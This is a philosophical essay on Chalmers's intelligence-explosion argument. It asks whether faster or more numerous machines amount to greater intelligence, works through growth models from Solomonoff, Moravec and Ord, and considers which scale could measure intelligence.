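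Suppose two copies of the same chip-designing program have the same information, but one runs on a computer that is twice as fast. If both run until they can't improve their designs any further, they will produce the same chip. The faster copy will finish in half the time, but G′ measures what a system can create, and Chalmers sets no time limit. G has therefore doubled while G′ has not changed, so strict tracking fails.

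A defender can repair this by adding a deadline. Let G′ be the fastest machine that a system can create within two years. The faster copy can now do four years' worth of thinking in those two years, and it may well design a better chip. This is enough for strict tracking if every doubling of speed takes the same amount of design work, as in the speed explosion.

Whether it does take the same amount depends on facts about chips, and it could easily take more. Each doubling may be harder to find than the last, and physical limits will eventually prevent further doublings. A factory that needs three months to make a chip also still needs three months when the designer thinks twice as fast, and a designer who has to wait for test results gains even less.

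Adding machines may be an easier way to increase capacity. If a society of machines ran its own mines, power stations and chip factories, twice as many machines might build twice as many new ones in the same time, much as a colony of bacteria doubles. This growth would require no new ideas, but a shortage of sites, metals or electricity would hinder it.

All of this assumes machines that can do the design or building work. A pocket calculator that runs a billion times faster still can't design chips. Chalmers allows G to track G′ only within a certain type of system, so a defender can legitimately limit the claim to systems that run a competent chip-designing program. But this restriction brings back something very like intelligence. Even if the program's competence doesn't grow from one generation to the next, the program must have it from the start, because more operations per second can't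 supply it.

Even if processing capacity explodes, premise 2 also requires it to loosely track something worth having, H. If H is the amount of arithmetic done in a day, processing capacity tracks it strictly, as almost anyone would expect. If H is scientific reasoning, whether processing capacity tracks it depends on what the program does with the extra operations.

The clerk who checked the books by adding up the columns would never have found the fraudulent supplier, however fast he added. For a program that works like the clerk, some levels of H are out of reach at any speed, so loose tracking fails. By contrast, a program that searches through every possible proof will, given enough speed, take less than a day to find any proof that exists, so its speed loosely tracks its ability to find proofs. But if the notation has 30 symbols, making the proof one symbol longer multiplies the search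 by 30, and there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ strings of 100 symbols to try, so loose tracking is almost useless here. Useful programs presumably fall somewhere between the clerk and the blind search, but we can't work out where from the definitions.

If H is intelligence in the sense of Chalmers's 2010 paper, processing capacity fails the test by definition, because extra speed alone doesn't count as extra intelligence there. In his 2012 reply to Hutter, Chalmers was less strict. He suggested separating improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms, then leaving it "as a matter for stipulation" which of them count as intelligence. That is a sensible way to decide how to use the word, but it can't make a faster machine discover something it would otherwise have missed.

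The argument from processing capacity is more plausible if a second capacity grows with it. Among the ways to weaken his premises, Chalmers mentions that two capacities, G and H, might amplify each other, so that neither is self-amplifying alone but high values of both lead to significantly higher values of each. Faster machines could run more of the experiments that lead to better designs, and better designers could build faster machines. This seems more realistic than an explosion in raw speed, but it is a different claim because it also needs growth in the ability to design.

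### The correlation obstacle

Chalmers summarizes his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". The *correlation obstacle* is the possibility that the second condition fails. Machines might become extremely good at programming without getting much better at solving scientific or social problems, waging war or making peace. He considers the strength of these correlations an open question and warns that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines.

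Chilson and Schwitzgebel give reasons to take the warning seriously. They expect AI to be what they call *strange intelligence*, superhuman in some areas, subhuman in others, and prone, even in areas where it excels, to errors that few people would make. Language models can already beat the average person on IQ tests. A high IQ may indicate some broader ability in people, but that is at best a correlation found in one species, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think a model's score shows that it can cope with a wide range of real situations. They also say that a silly mistake doesn't by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

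Chalmers has two replies. First, an explosion needs only one type of machine for which the correlations hold. Second, G can track H′, the capacity to *create* systems with H, instead of H itself. A brilliant designer may be no happier than anyone else, but it might be able to design happy beings. Happiness could then explode in the designer's successors, or in a separate line of offshoots.

The second reply is a good one, and the history of game-playing programs supports it. AlphaGo Zero played Go far better than the people who programmed it. Similarly, a machine that writes programs might be hopeless at science and still write a program that is great at it.

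The reply helps less with science than with Go. A scientific theory may take years to test, and a programmer that can't recognise good science will struggle to produce a good scientist. As Chalmers acknowledges, the designer must also want to build the offshoots, so the reply avoids the correlation obstacle partly by relying more on motivation.

Chalmers says that design capacity will plausibly track the capacity to create systems with other abilities, and he suspects that enough abilities will correlate to make any explosion an interesting one. That suspicion is reasonable for design capacity, but it gives no particular reason to expect the same of processing speed, because a faster chip can run a scientific program but someone still has to write it.

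### Did Chalmers confuse intelligence with computing power?

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, one of the argument's harshest early critics, heard Chalmers present it in a talk in New York before the paper came out. By his account, Chalmers extrapolated from the extraordinary growth of computing power to an explosion of intelligence. Pigliucci objected that computing power isn't intelligence, since computers already calculated far faster than people and were nowhere near intelligent. When he raised the point, Chalmers denied having used the word "extrapolation", but the colleagues Pigliucci checked with all remembered Chalmers using it.

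The charge doesn't fit Chalmers's paper, whatever happened in the talk. He treats software as the main obstacle and writes that "hardware extrapolation is not a good guide here". None of his three main premises mentions computing power. Chalmers could have used Pigliucci's observation about fast but unintelligent computers himself.

The charge is still partly right. Chalmers introduces the speed explosion with the doubling of processor speeds, and he expects AI+ soon after AI partly because computer products always become obsolete quickly. This extrapolates from the history of technology, though not from processor speeds alone. He also relies on fast hardware for his timetable, but not for his conclusion.

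Pigliucci's better complaint was that Chalmers retreated to an unspecified quantity G, connected by an unspecified function to an unspecified set of abilities. The paper does specify the connection, through the precise relations of strict and loose tracking, but it never specifies a particular G and H. This makes the argument very general, but nobody can test it until someone specifies both.

### Understanding, bodies and computational class

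Three commentators in the 2012 symposium thought Chalmers had left out something essential to human intelligence. In Awret's summary, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield held that the brain doesn't work by computation and that consciousness is crucial for values, understanding and wisdom. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that a brain is inseparable from its surroundings and doesn't just process symbols. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn stressed that the meaning of information depends on its context, and regarded culture as a vital part of intelligence.

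Chalmers replied that "nothing in the original argument turns on equating intelligence with information-processing". Anyone who thinks that intelligence is really understanding can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" in the argument. The argument would then be that people could create machines that understand as much as we do, then machines that understand more, and those would create machines that understand more still.

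The argument is still valid with understanding in place of intelligence, but it is harder to defend. The original argument used a behavioural measure of intelligence, so it didn't matter whether a perfect emulation of a brain was conscious. If understanding requires consciousness, as Greenfield seems to think, the argument needs an extra premise that the emulation would be conscious too. Chalmers argues elsewhere in the 2010 paper that a system with the right computational structure would have the important inner aspects of a mind, but this is one of the most disputed questions in philosophy. It also isn't obvious that greater understanding brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to create things that understand.

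Chalmers says that designers could give the AI a body and a culture by putting it in a robot among other intelligent systems, or by simulating its physical and cultural environment along with its brain. Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values might gradually halt an explosion, as a shortage of resources might. His only reason was that values need a rich environment, so Chalmers answers that an AI with a rich environment would not have this problem.

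These replies defend Chalmers's argument better than they defend the case for an explosion of processing capacity. A robot that learns by handling real objects can't learn a thousand times faster just by having a processor that is a thousand times faster, because the objects still fall at the same speed. Simulating the surroundings avoids the wait, but Chalmers concedes that it may take more resources than simulating a brain alone. If Heylighen is right about how much intelligence depends on the environment, much of the new processing capacity will go to simulating the world, leaving less for thinking.

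The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord made a very different objection, which equates levels of intelligence with classes of computation. Ordinary computers are *Turing machines*, named after Alan Turing's mathematical model of step-by-step procedures. A *super-Turing* machine could solve problems that no ordinary program can, such as deciding, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. According to Chalmers, Bringsjord argued that a Turing-level system can never create a super-Turing one, so a series that begins with ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence. Bringsjord added that humans are above the Turing level, in which case ordinary AI could never match us.

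Chalmers finds two faults with each claim. If humans are Turing-level systems, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class, and that class may have plenty of room above Einstein. Also, the mathematics only rules out a computer creating a super-Turing machine from its own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can reproduce, an AI that could manipulate them might use them to build such a machine. Against the second claim, Chalmers sees little reason to believe that humans are above the Turing level. Even if we are, he repeats his answer to Penrose, that engineers could use whatever natural processes our brains use.

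The first of these points is enough to defeat Bringsjord's main argument, because a measure that puts a mouse and Einstein at the same level is not a measure of intelligence in any ordinary sense. The measure would also make processing capacity irrelevant. Even a billionfold increase in speed would add nothing to a machine's intelligence, because a slow computer can compute anything a fast one can, given enough time and memory.

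## Would faster or more numerous machines be enough?

In November 1996, Yudkowsky argued on an internet mailing list that a singularity didn't require any improvement in the quality of thinking. He started from Moore's law, under which computing power doubles every two years. Once programs do the research, he reasoned, it will double every two years of the programs' own time. Each doubling would make the programs run twice as fast, so the next would take half as much calendar time, and computing power would become infinite four years after the programs reached human level. He concluded that "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". The same month, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay, *Staring Into The Singularity*, which contains the same argument.

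The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, as in Chalmers's four-year example, but without the gains in intelligence.

Hutter calls this reasoning "Solomonoff's law", and Ord also credits the series to Solomonoff. But Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, made a different argument. He imagined machines with roughly the problem-solving ability of one human scientist, which become cheaper every year, so that a fixed budget buys more and more of them. Let *c* be the size of the whole community of computer scientists, human and artificial, with the human community counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending. Two equations connect them:

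- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*, so the community grows faster when the budget is larger or machines are cheaper.
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*, so machines get cheaper faster when the community is larger.

Solomonoff set the constant *A* at about 0.173, which means that a community of size 1 halves the cost of computing every four years, and a community of size 2 halves it every two. If the annual budget could buy one extra community at the starting price, *c* becomes infinite in less than five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the explosion by only about 17 years because the same budget buys more computing each year as prices fall.

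He admitted that "infinity is a bit high" and predicted at least hundredfold growth in the 11-year case, enough to produce a century's worth of inventions in one year. He also said that only faith, based on past performance, supported the assumption that undiscovered technologies would keep costs falling.

Solomonoff's model describes a population explosion, and Yudkowsky's describes a speed explosion. Neither requires any researcher to be a better thinker than the first human-level machine.

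The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied to Yudkowsky that computing power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky hadn't shown that computing power would double every two subjective years. Another subscriber, William Kitchen (1996), rejected the first objection because the argument starts with machines that are already as intelligent as people, but he agreed with the second. Engineers already used computers to design computers, and there were many more engineers than there had been a few decades earlier. The two-year doubling time was therefore achieved by a workforce that kept growing and getting better tools, and a team of constant size and ability might have taken longer over each doubling.

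The speed argument can still hold if each doubling is somewhat harder than the last. Suppose each doubling takes 50% more work than the one before, so that the designers need two years of their own time, then three, then four and a half. Because their speed also doubles each time, these take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 calendar years, and the whole series ends within eight years. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the added speed only offsets the added work, and every doubling takes two calendar years, as in ordinary Moore's law. If the work more than doubles each time, progress slows down.

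Yudkowsky later became more cautious about what faster computers do for their designers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked what would happen if engineers at the chip maker Intel received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, and he doubted that chips would start improving ten times as fast. This is a reasonable guess about better tools, but it is weaker evidence about designers who are themselves programs, because the engineers' brains would still run at their usual speed.

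### Waiting for the factory

Even an infinitely fast designer has to wait for somebody to make the chip. Suppose manufacturing takes six months of the original two-year cycle and nobody can shorten it. The other 18 months are design work, which takes half as long each time the designers double in speed. The first doubling then takes 24 months, the second 15, the third ten and a half, and the tenth six months and one day.

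| Doublings completed | Speed | Years needed if every cycle takes two years | If the whole cycle shortens | If six months of it can't shorten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 times | 6 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 32 times | 10 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 20 | just under 4 | 8 |
| 20 | about a million times | 40 | just under 4 | 13 |

In the last column, growth settles at one doubling every six months. That is four times the pace of Moore's law and would transform the computer industry, but it is still ordinary exponential growth, so nothing becomes infinite. By the tenth doubling, the designers spend nearly all their time waiting for the factory, because they think 1,024 times as fast as people and six months feels like 512 years to them.

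They would presumably use those centuries to prepare something better than another doubling. Suppose they got so good at this that every six-month cycle *squared* the machines' speed, from 2 times the original to 4, then 16, then 256. After ten cycles, or five years, the speed would be a 309-digit multiple of the original. That is absurd, but the speed would still be finite then and at every later date.

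In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord proves that this holds however large the gains are. He calls the time that one turn of the improvement loop takes the *generation time*. If improvement comes in separate steps, growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, however many turns there are.
2. The gains add up without bound.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many turns finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't produce an infinite result. If the second fails, the gains never pass some fixed level, even after infinitely many turns. If both hold, infinitely many turns finish by a certain date, and their combined gains exceed every finite level.

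The second condition is easy to meet. The gains can even shrink, since 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … eventually passes any number. The first condition is much stricter, because generation times can approach zero without having a finite total. This happens if they are a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, although the first million add up to about 14 years. If they are a year, a quarter of a year, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, all the generations fit into about 20 months.

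Large gains can't make growth singular if the loop shortens too slowly. Ord compares two cases. In the first, the gains far exceed those of ordinary exponential growth, but the growth is not singular because the *n*th turn takes 1/*n* as long as the first turn. In the second, the *n*th turn adds only 1/*n*, but the growth is singular because each turn takes 1/*n*^1.01 as long as the first turn, which is very slightly less than 1/*n*.

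Singular growth can still be slow for a long time. If the second case starts at a level of 1 and its first turn takes a year, it reaches a hundred times its starting level after about 63 years and the singularity after about 101. The machines in the factory example grow a hundredfold in six and a half years, though their growth is never singular. The factory is therefore probably the greater concern for people worried about an explosion. Ord warns that making AI research ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

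The roboticist Hans Moravec found a closely related boundary much earlier, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He modelled a world where computers produce new knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power, and that knowledge improves computers. Growth is exponential if total computing power is proportional to knowledge, but he was surprised to find that there is a singularity if it is proportional to the *square* of knowledge. He got the square by supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge. In this model, either faster machines or more numerous machines alone produce exponential growth, but the two together produce a singularity.

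A 2003 sequel, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that any power above 1, not just the square, produces a singularity, though it arrives later as the power approaches 1. With a power of 1.1 it arrives ten times as late as with a power of 2, and with a power of 1.01 a hundred times as late. The sequel also gave formulas that grow slightly faster than simple proportion and produce enormously rapid growth without a singularity.

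Ord restates Moravec's condition in terms of the speed of each generation of machines. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design its successor, and the second, third and fourth are two, three and four times as fast as the first. The waits are then two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on. The first two are the same as in Yudkowsky's series, but a thousand generations take 15 years, and the total grows without limit. If the later generations are instead four, nine and sixteen times as fast, infinitely many of them fit into about three years and four months. The boundary is between these two patterns, and speed has to increase only slightly faster than in the first for growth to be singular. Forecasters with only a few early data points could hardly tell whether growth was singular.

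Moravec's equations also assume that faster computers add to knowledge immediately, with no delay for manufacturing. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's finest chips takes decades, and finding a better way to train a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but this is a small part of what makes a system better at research, so he expects the gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves. He thinks an explosion could plausibly begin with growth at human speed, accelerate as generation times shrink, settle into much faster exponential growth, and then level off.

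The theorem applies to intelligence as well as to speed. If intelligence rose tenfold in every generation but each generation took a year, growth would be very fast but not singular. If intelligence rose by only one point per generation but the generations shortened fast enough, growth would be singular. The claim that everything goes to infinity in four years therefore depends mainly on how quickly each generation can produce the next. Either more intelligent or faster designers might help to shorten that time.

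### Is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

Hanson's first objection was that computing power isn't smartness. The best way to assess this objection is to ask what gets faster, as Hutter does for an "agent", a program that acts in some environment.

If the agent and its whole environment speed up together, as in Hutter's simulated world, the agent makes the same decisions as before, only sooner. Chalmers replied that the inhabitants would probably notice the speedup, because some processes around them wouldn't have accelerated. That seems right, but noticing the change wouldn't make them more intelligent.

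If the agent speeds up but its environment doesn't, it has more time to think about each observation. Suppose a doctor has one blood test and an extra week to consider it. She will think of rarer diseases and catch some of her own mistakes, so her diagnosis will probably improve. After a few days, though, a second blood test would help more than further thought. Hutter expects faster agents to make better decisions, but suspects that anyone can do only so much with limited information. The chip designers are in this position during their 512 years of waiting, since they have had plenty of time to think about the last chip and can't test the next one.

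If only the environment speeds up, the doctor instead receives test results faster than she can read them, so her decisions are better informed but less carefully considered. Hutter points out that this can still be an improvement for anyone held up by slow colleagues. But a mind with limited computing power can process only so much information.

Adding more agents at the same speed doesn't make any of them more intelligent. The society may produce more inventions per year, and Hutter allows that it might count as a more intelligent "super-organism", as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. But he sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

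Solomonoff was more optimistic, at least about capacity inside a single machine. In an afterthought to his article, he claimed that multiplying a machine's processing capacity multiplies its scientific output by a much larger factor. He argued that two scientists share ideas mostly by talking, which conveys little of what each knows, whereas every part of one large machine has detailed access to every other part. He gave no evidence beyond this comparison with people. His claim is plausible for experts who know different things, since a metallurgist and an optician who shared one head might see a connection that neither would have thought to mention. It is less plausible for two copies of one program, because they start with the same knowledge and blind spots.

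How much speed improves decisions also depends on the task. Machines can easily learn unbeatable strategies for tic-tac-toe, and a machine that has learned one will play no better if it becomes a thousand times faster. A machine could also play chess perfectly by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game, but Hutter says this isn't feasible in our universe. Chess machines can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play as they become faster, without reaching it. Science presumably has even more room for improvement than chess, although scientists can't examine every continuation because they don't have a complete list of nature's rules.

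The program also has to make good use of the extra computing. Many AI programs give better answers the longer they run. Hutter notes that some eventually find the best possible answer to simple, well-defined search and planning problems, but level off below it on more realistic problems that involve learning. On his view, more processing capacity doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, but an explosion on a fixed amount of computing is implausible, even with better algorithms.

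### The instant Manhattan Project

Chalmers agreed with Hutter that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. His example was a being that does the Manhattan Project's work in one second. He had earlier compared this being to a person among dogs, and he added that the gap would be even wider if it did the work of hundreds of AI+ systems instead of human geniuses.

The comparison with dogs weakens Chalmers's argument. Hutter observes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. In 1993, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. A dog sped up as much as Chalmers's being, about 50 billion times, would live through some 1,600 years every second without getting any closer to building an atomic bomb. The being is impressive because Chalmers built it out of a few hundred geniuses, and its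 thoughts, slowed down enough, would be their discussions of physics.

This would be little comfort to anyone who had to compete with the being, because it could go through every argument its rivals were going to think of long before they did. Extreme speed added to human genius may well be close enough to superintelligence for Chalmers's practical purposes.

The being still couldn't have built the bomb in a second. Much of the project's time and most of its money went into industrial plants for producing enriched uranium and plutonium. Thinking faster wouldn't have made the plutonium accumulate faster, so the being has the same problem as the chip designers.

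Chalmers's proposal to stipulate which gains count as intelligence relies on separating speed from algorithms. The distinction is clear enough when engineers install a faster chip. It is less clear when a programmer rewrites a program to give exactly the same answers with half the operations. The algorithm has improved, but the only visible effect is speed, and Hutter asks whether the faster program is really more intelligent. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) suggest a definition of intelligence that penalises the use of resources, and by that definition it would be. In December 1996, a few weeks after arguing that speed was all anyone needed, Yudkowsky (1996) defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. By his definition, the faster program would probably not be more intelligent.

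The difference that matters most for an explosion is whether the new program finds an answer sooner than the old one would have, or finds one that the old program would never have found at any speed. A stipulation can settle these cases, but it hides that difference.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Nick Bostrom draws this distinction in his definitions. His early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and leaves open how anyone might build one. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least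 as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Faster machines and more numerous machines are best at different kinds of work. Large groups do well on problems that they can split into parts, such as checking ten thousand designs. Speed helps more with a long series of steps that each depend on the one before, as in a mathematical proof.

Bostrom thinks that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so in the long run all three can solve the same problems. If none of them builds the others, he considers quality the most capable form, because it could grasp problems that the other two could not solve directly. The size of each advantage also matters, since a slight advantage in quality might count for less than a millionfold advantage in speed.

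The first part of this view is the best defence of the speed argument. If ordinary human researchers would need 50 years to design a machine more intelligent than themselves, the same researchers running a thousand times as fast could do the thinking in 18 days, without first becoming more intelligent. But running them faster wouldn't help if human-level researchers could never design such a machine, however long they worked.

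Yudkowsky came to defend his series in much the same way. By 1998 he no longer thought it described a plausible future, since nothing justified an endless run of doublings and the series left out "increases in intelligence rather than mere speed". He kept it as a "least-case argument" (Yudkowsky 1998). A sceptic who accepts that the world might be unrecognisable to us in a million or a billion years already believes that the change is possible and objects only to the date. But machines that think fast enough could fit a billion years of thought into a short time.

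This is a good reply to people who think superintelligence is possible but too far off to worry about. However, a billion ordinary years would include a billion years of experiments as well as thought. If only the thinkers speed up, they can run very few of those experiments.

Faster chips would help AI researchers more than most other scientists, because many of their experiments are programs. If every chip becomes twice as fast, an artificial researcher thinks twice as fast and its training runs take half the time. This resembles Hutter's case in which the agent and its environment speed up together. Nobody becomes more intelligent, but each cycle of research takes less time. Running more copies of the researcher on a fixed stock of chips would not have this advantage, because each additional copy would take computing power away from the experiments.

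## On what scale could intelligence be said to explode?

To call growth an explosion, we have to say how much something has grown. That is easy for processing capacity, which is measured in operations per second. Intelligence has no such unit, so it is unclear what Chalmers's machines gain when each is "10% more intelligent" than the last.

To call one system twice as intelligent as another, we need a scale with equal units and a zero that means none at all. Weight has both, so a bag that weighs twice as much as another in kilos also weighs twice as much in pounds. Celsius has equal units but an arbitrary zero, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50. A ranking, such as the final table of a chess tournament, shows only the order of the players, so we can't conclude from it that the winner is four times as good as the player in fourth place. IQ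 is closer to a ranking. Test designers set the average at 100 and space the other scores by how rare they are, so a person who scores 140 isn't twice as intelligent as one who scores 70.

Chalmers's formal proof divides one system's intelligence score by another's, so it requires more than a ranking. He admits that the argument can fail on a logarithmic scale, which preserves the ranking but changes the ratios.

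Suppose successive machines score 100, 110, 121 and so on, gaining 10% each time. Other scales can keep the same machines in the same order but show different rates of growth. The base-10 logarithms of the scores are 2, 2.041 and 2.083, rising by about 0.041 each time. On that scale, the percentage gain starts at 2.1% and keeps shrinking, and a hundredfold increase takes 4,784 generations instead of 49. Dividing each original score by itself plus 100 gives 0.5, 0.524, 0.548 and so on. This series never reaches 1, so no machine is ever twice as intelligent as the first on that scale.

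Chalmers's requirement that the scale fit our intuitions about intelligence excludes some silly scales, but it isn't enough to settle which scale to use. For example, he defines superintelligence as a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. If the mouse scores 1 point and the human 100, and "as far" refers to the difference, superintelligence starts at 199 points. Machines that start at 100 points and improve by 10% per generation get there in eight generations. If "as far" refers to the ratio, superintelligence starts at 10,000 points and takes 49 generations. I doubt that anyone has a firm intuition about which reading is right, and the mouse's score was also arbitrary.

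### Chess ratings and failure rates

The Elo scale in chess predicts the results of games. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has ten-to-one odds of winning, counting a draw as half a win. These predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change none of them. A player rated 2,800 therefore isn't twice as good as one rated 1,400.

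In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity called strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds in a game between them, so a player rated 2,800 is about 3,160 times as strong as one rated 1,400. If a program gains a steady 50 points a year, its Elo rating rises linearly, but its strength grows by 33% a year, since 10^(50/400) is about 1.33, and rises tenfold every eight years. Both descriptions are correct, but Ord thinks this confuses people who contrast the merely linear progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere.

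Hutter gives a more extreme example. Suppose a program's chess skill, *I*, is measured from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play, and rises steadily until it reaches 1 on a certain date. Skill doesn't explode on this scale, but if we measure it by 1/(1−*I*) instead, the program scores 10 when *I* is 0.9, 1,000 when *I* is 0.999, and infinity when its play becomes perfect. Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity that probably involves no real explosion of intelligence. He finds the original scale more plausible, because an extra 0.001 of skill seems like a tiny improvement anywhere on the scale.

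That seems right for chess, but the same formula is useful for measuring reliability. It converts the share of tasks done correctly into the number of tasks per failure, the two scales used earlier for programming ability. The last column below assumes that failures are independent and that one failure ruins the whole series.

| Tasks done correctly | Tasks per failure | Chance of 1,000 correct in a row |
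|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | effectively zero |
| 99% | 100 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 90% |

The first column rises slowly towards a limit, the second grows exponentially, and the third stays almost flat before rising sharply. When the success rate improves from 99% to 99.9%, a customer with one task will barely notice, but a company with 1,000 tasks a day will see its daily failures fall from ten to one. Someone who needs 1,000 steps in a row to go right will see the machine go from almost never succeeding to often succeeding.

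The right scale therefore depends on the machine's job, which in an intelligence explosion is designing the next machine. If that design takes many steps and one undetected mistake ruins the result, a small gain in reliability could greatly increase design capacity. The gain will matter much less if designers can find and fix their mistakes as they go.

### The Legg-Hutter scale

Hutter and the computer scientist Shane Legg proposed a general scale for intelligence in 2007. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score, Υ, is its expected success averaged over all the environments it might face, with simpler environments counting for more:

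Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

In this formula, π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected success in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. AIXI would need infinite computing power, so no real computer can run it, but machines could get closer and closer to it.

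Hutter accepts that, at face value, an upper bound makes an intelligence explosion impossible. How much the bound matters depends on where we are on the scale. If we score 0.5 out of 1, no machine can be even twice as intelligent as we are. If we score 0.0001, there is room for nearly a ten-thousandfold increase. Hutter doubts that we are close to the top but can't rule it out. If we are, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us but still comprehensible.

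Even a low ceiling wouldn't be very reassuring, because a machine could become a vastly better chip designer while its score hardly moved. A world with chip factories presumably takes a long program to simulate, so it would have a very small weight in the average. Hutter makes a related point about agents near the top, where a tiny advantage in Υ might decide which of them survives.

Rescaling can also remove the ceiling, as it did for chess. If we measure agents by 1 divided by the difference between their score and AIXI's, the numbers can grow without limit. AIXI outranks every other agent under any rescaling, but how far it is above us depends on the scale we choose.

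Intelligence on this scale depends unusually directly on processing capacity. AIXI's method is already fully specified, and Hutter imagines a society of agents that all try to be AIXI and fall short only because their computing power is limited. For agents like these, more computing would bring more intelligence, although the definition doesn't give the amount they would need to match a person.

### What survives a change of scale

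Some claims about growth are true on one scale and false on another. Suppose a score is 2 after one year, 16 after two, 512 after three and 65,536 after four. This is faster than exponential growth, because the score is multiplied by a larger number each year. But the base-2 logarithms of these scores are 1, 4, 9 and 16, which is slower than exponential growth. So the claim that AI progress has become "super-exponential" tells us little unless we know the scale.

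Ord shows that singular growth depends less on the choice of scale. He calls two measures *similar* if each grows without limit whenever the other does. A score and its logarithm are similar. If the score passes every finite level before some date, its logarithm does too, although the logarithm passes each level later. Switching between the two scales therefore can't create or remove a singularity.

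Most changes of scale don't affect whether growth becomes infinite, but hardly anybody expects real growth to become infinite. Whether growth is accelerating is a much more practical question for forecasters, but the answer depends on the scale.

Even a singularity on one measure can disappear on another if the two measures aren't similar. When a system's number of tasks per failure goes to infinity, its reliability only reaches 100%. Ord calls this a *coordinate singularity*, a term he takes from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary from within which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from his coordinates, whereas no change of coordinates removes the singularity at the centre.

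Ord applies the same reasoning to computational efficiency. If efficiency rose without limit, a machine could do unlimited thinking on a fixed stock of chips, which would solve many problems. But much recent progress in AI has come from training systems on tasks where a program can check the answer. Ord thinks performance may level off on tasks without such a check, so efficiency could become infinite while the machine remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking. An explosion in processing capacity might therefore not produce an intelligence explosion.

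### Chollet's alternative

The scales discussed so far all measure what a system can do. In 2019, two years after his essay against the intelligence explosion, Chollet argued that this is the wrong thing to measure. By Ord's account, Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns a wide variety of abilities. Ord summarises this as capability per unit of input, where inputs can include training data, computing power and whatever knowledge the designers built in. By this definition, someone who learns a language in a month is more intelligent than someone who takes ten years to reach the same standard.

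Whether rapid growth in ability counts as an intelligence explosion depends on how intelligence is defined. Suppose a company trains a new model with ten times as much data and computing power, and the new model can do twice as much as the old one. Most people would call it more intelligent, but on Chollet's definition it may be less intelligent, because it got less out of each unit of input. In this sense, extra processing capacity alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion, but algorithms that let a system learn more from the same data and computing power can. Chollet's definition therefore counts as intelligence some gains that other writers would treat as mere efficiency.

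This definition is attractive, particularly to anyone who suspects that AI companies raise their test scores by using more data. It still has the problem of scale, though, since we have to measure capability before we can divide it by anything. If the scale's zero is arbitrary, moving it can change which of two programs ranks as the better learner. Suppose one chess program reaches a rating of 1,000 after a million practice games, and another reaches 1,800 after two million. The first seems to be the better learner, with 1,000 points per million games against 900. Subtracting 500 points from every rating would change none of Elo's predictions, but the figures would become 500 and 650, and the second program would be ahead.

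### Is there one general ability to measure?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel objected that people could weight mental tasks differently and so rank the same systems differently. The objection has less force if systems that do well on one kind of task also do well on the others, because most weightings would then produce similar rankings. In people, this pattern is the basis of *g*. Researchers have recently looked for the same pattern in AI systems' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems.

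Studies that look for a general factor in language models' scores mostly find one. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores among 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a figure of 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. It also offers an explanation other than general intelligence, which is that many of the benchmarks measure the same thing.

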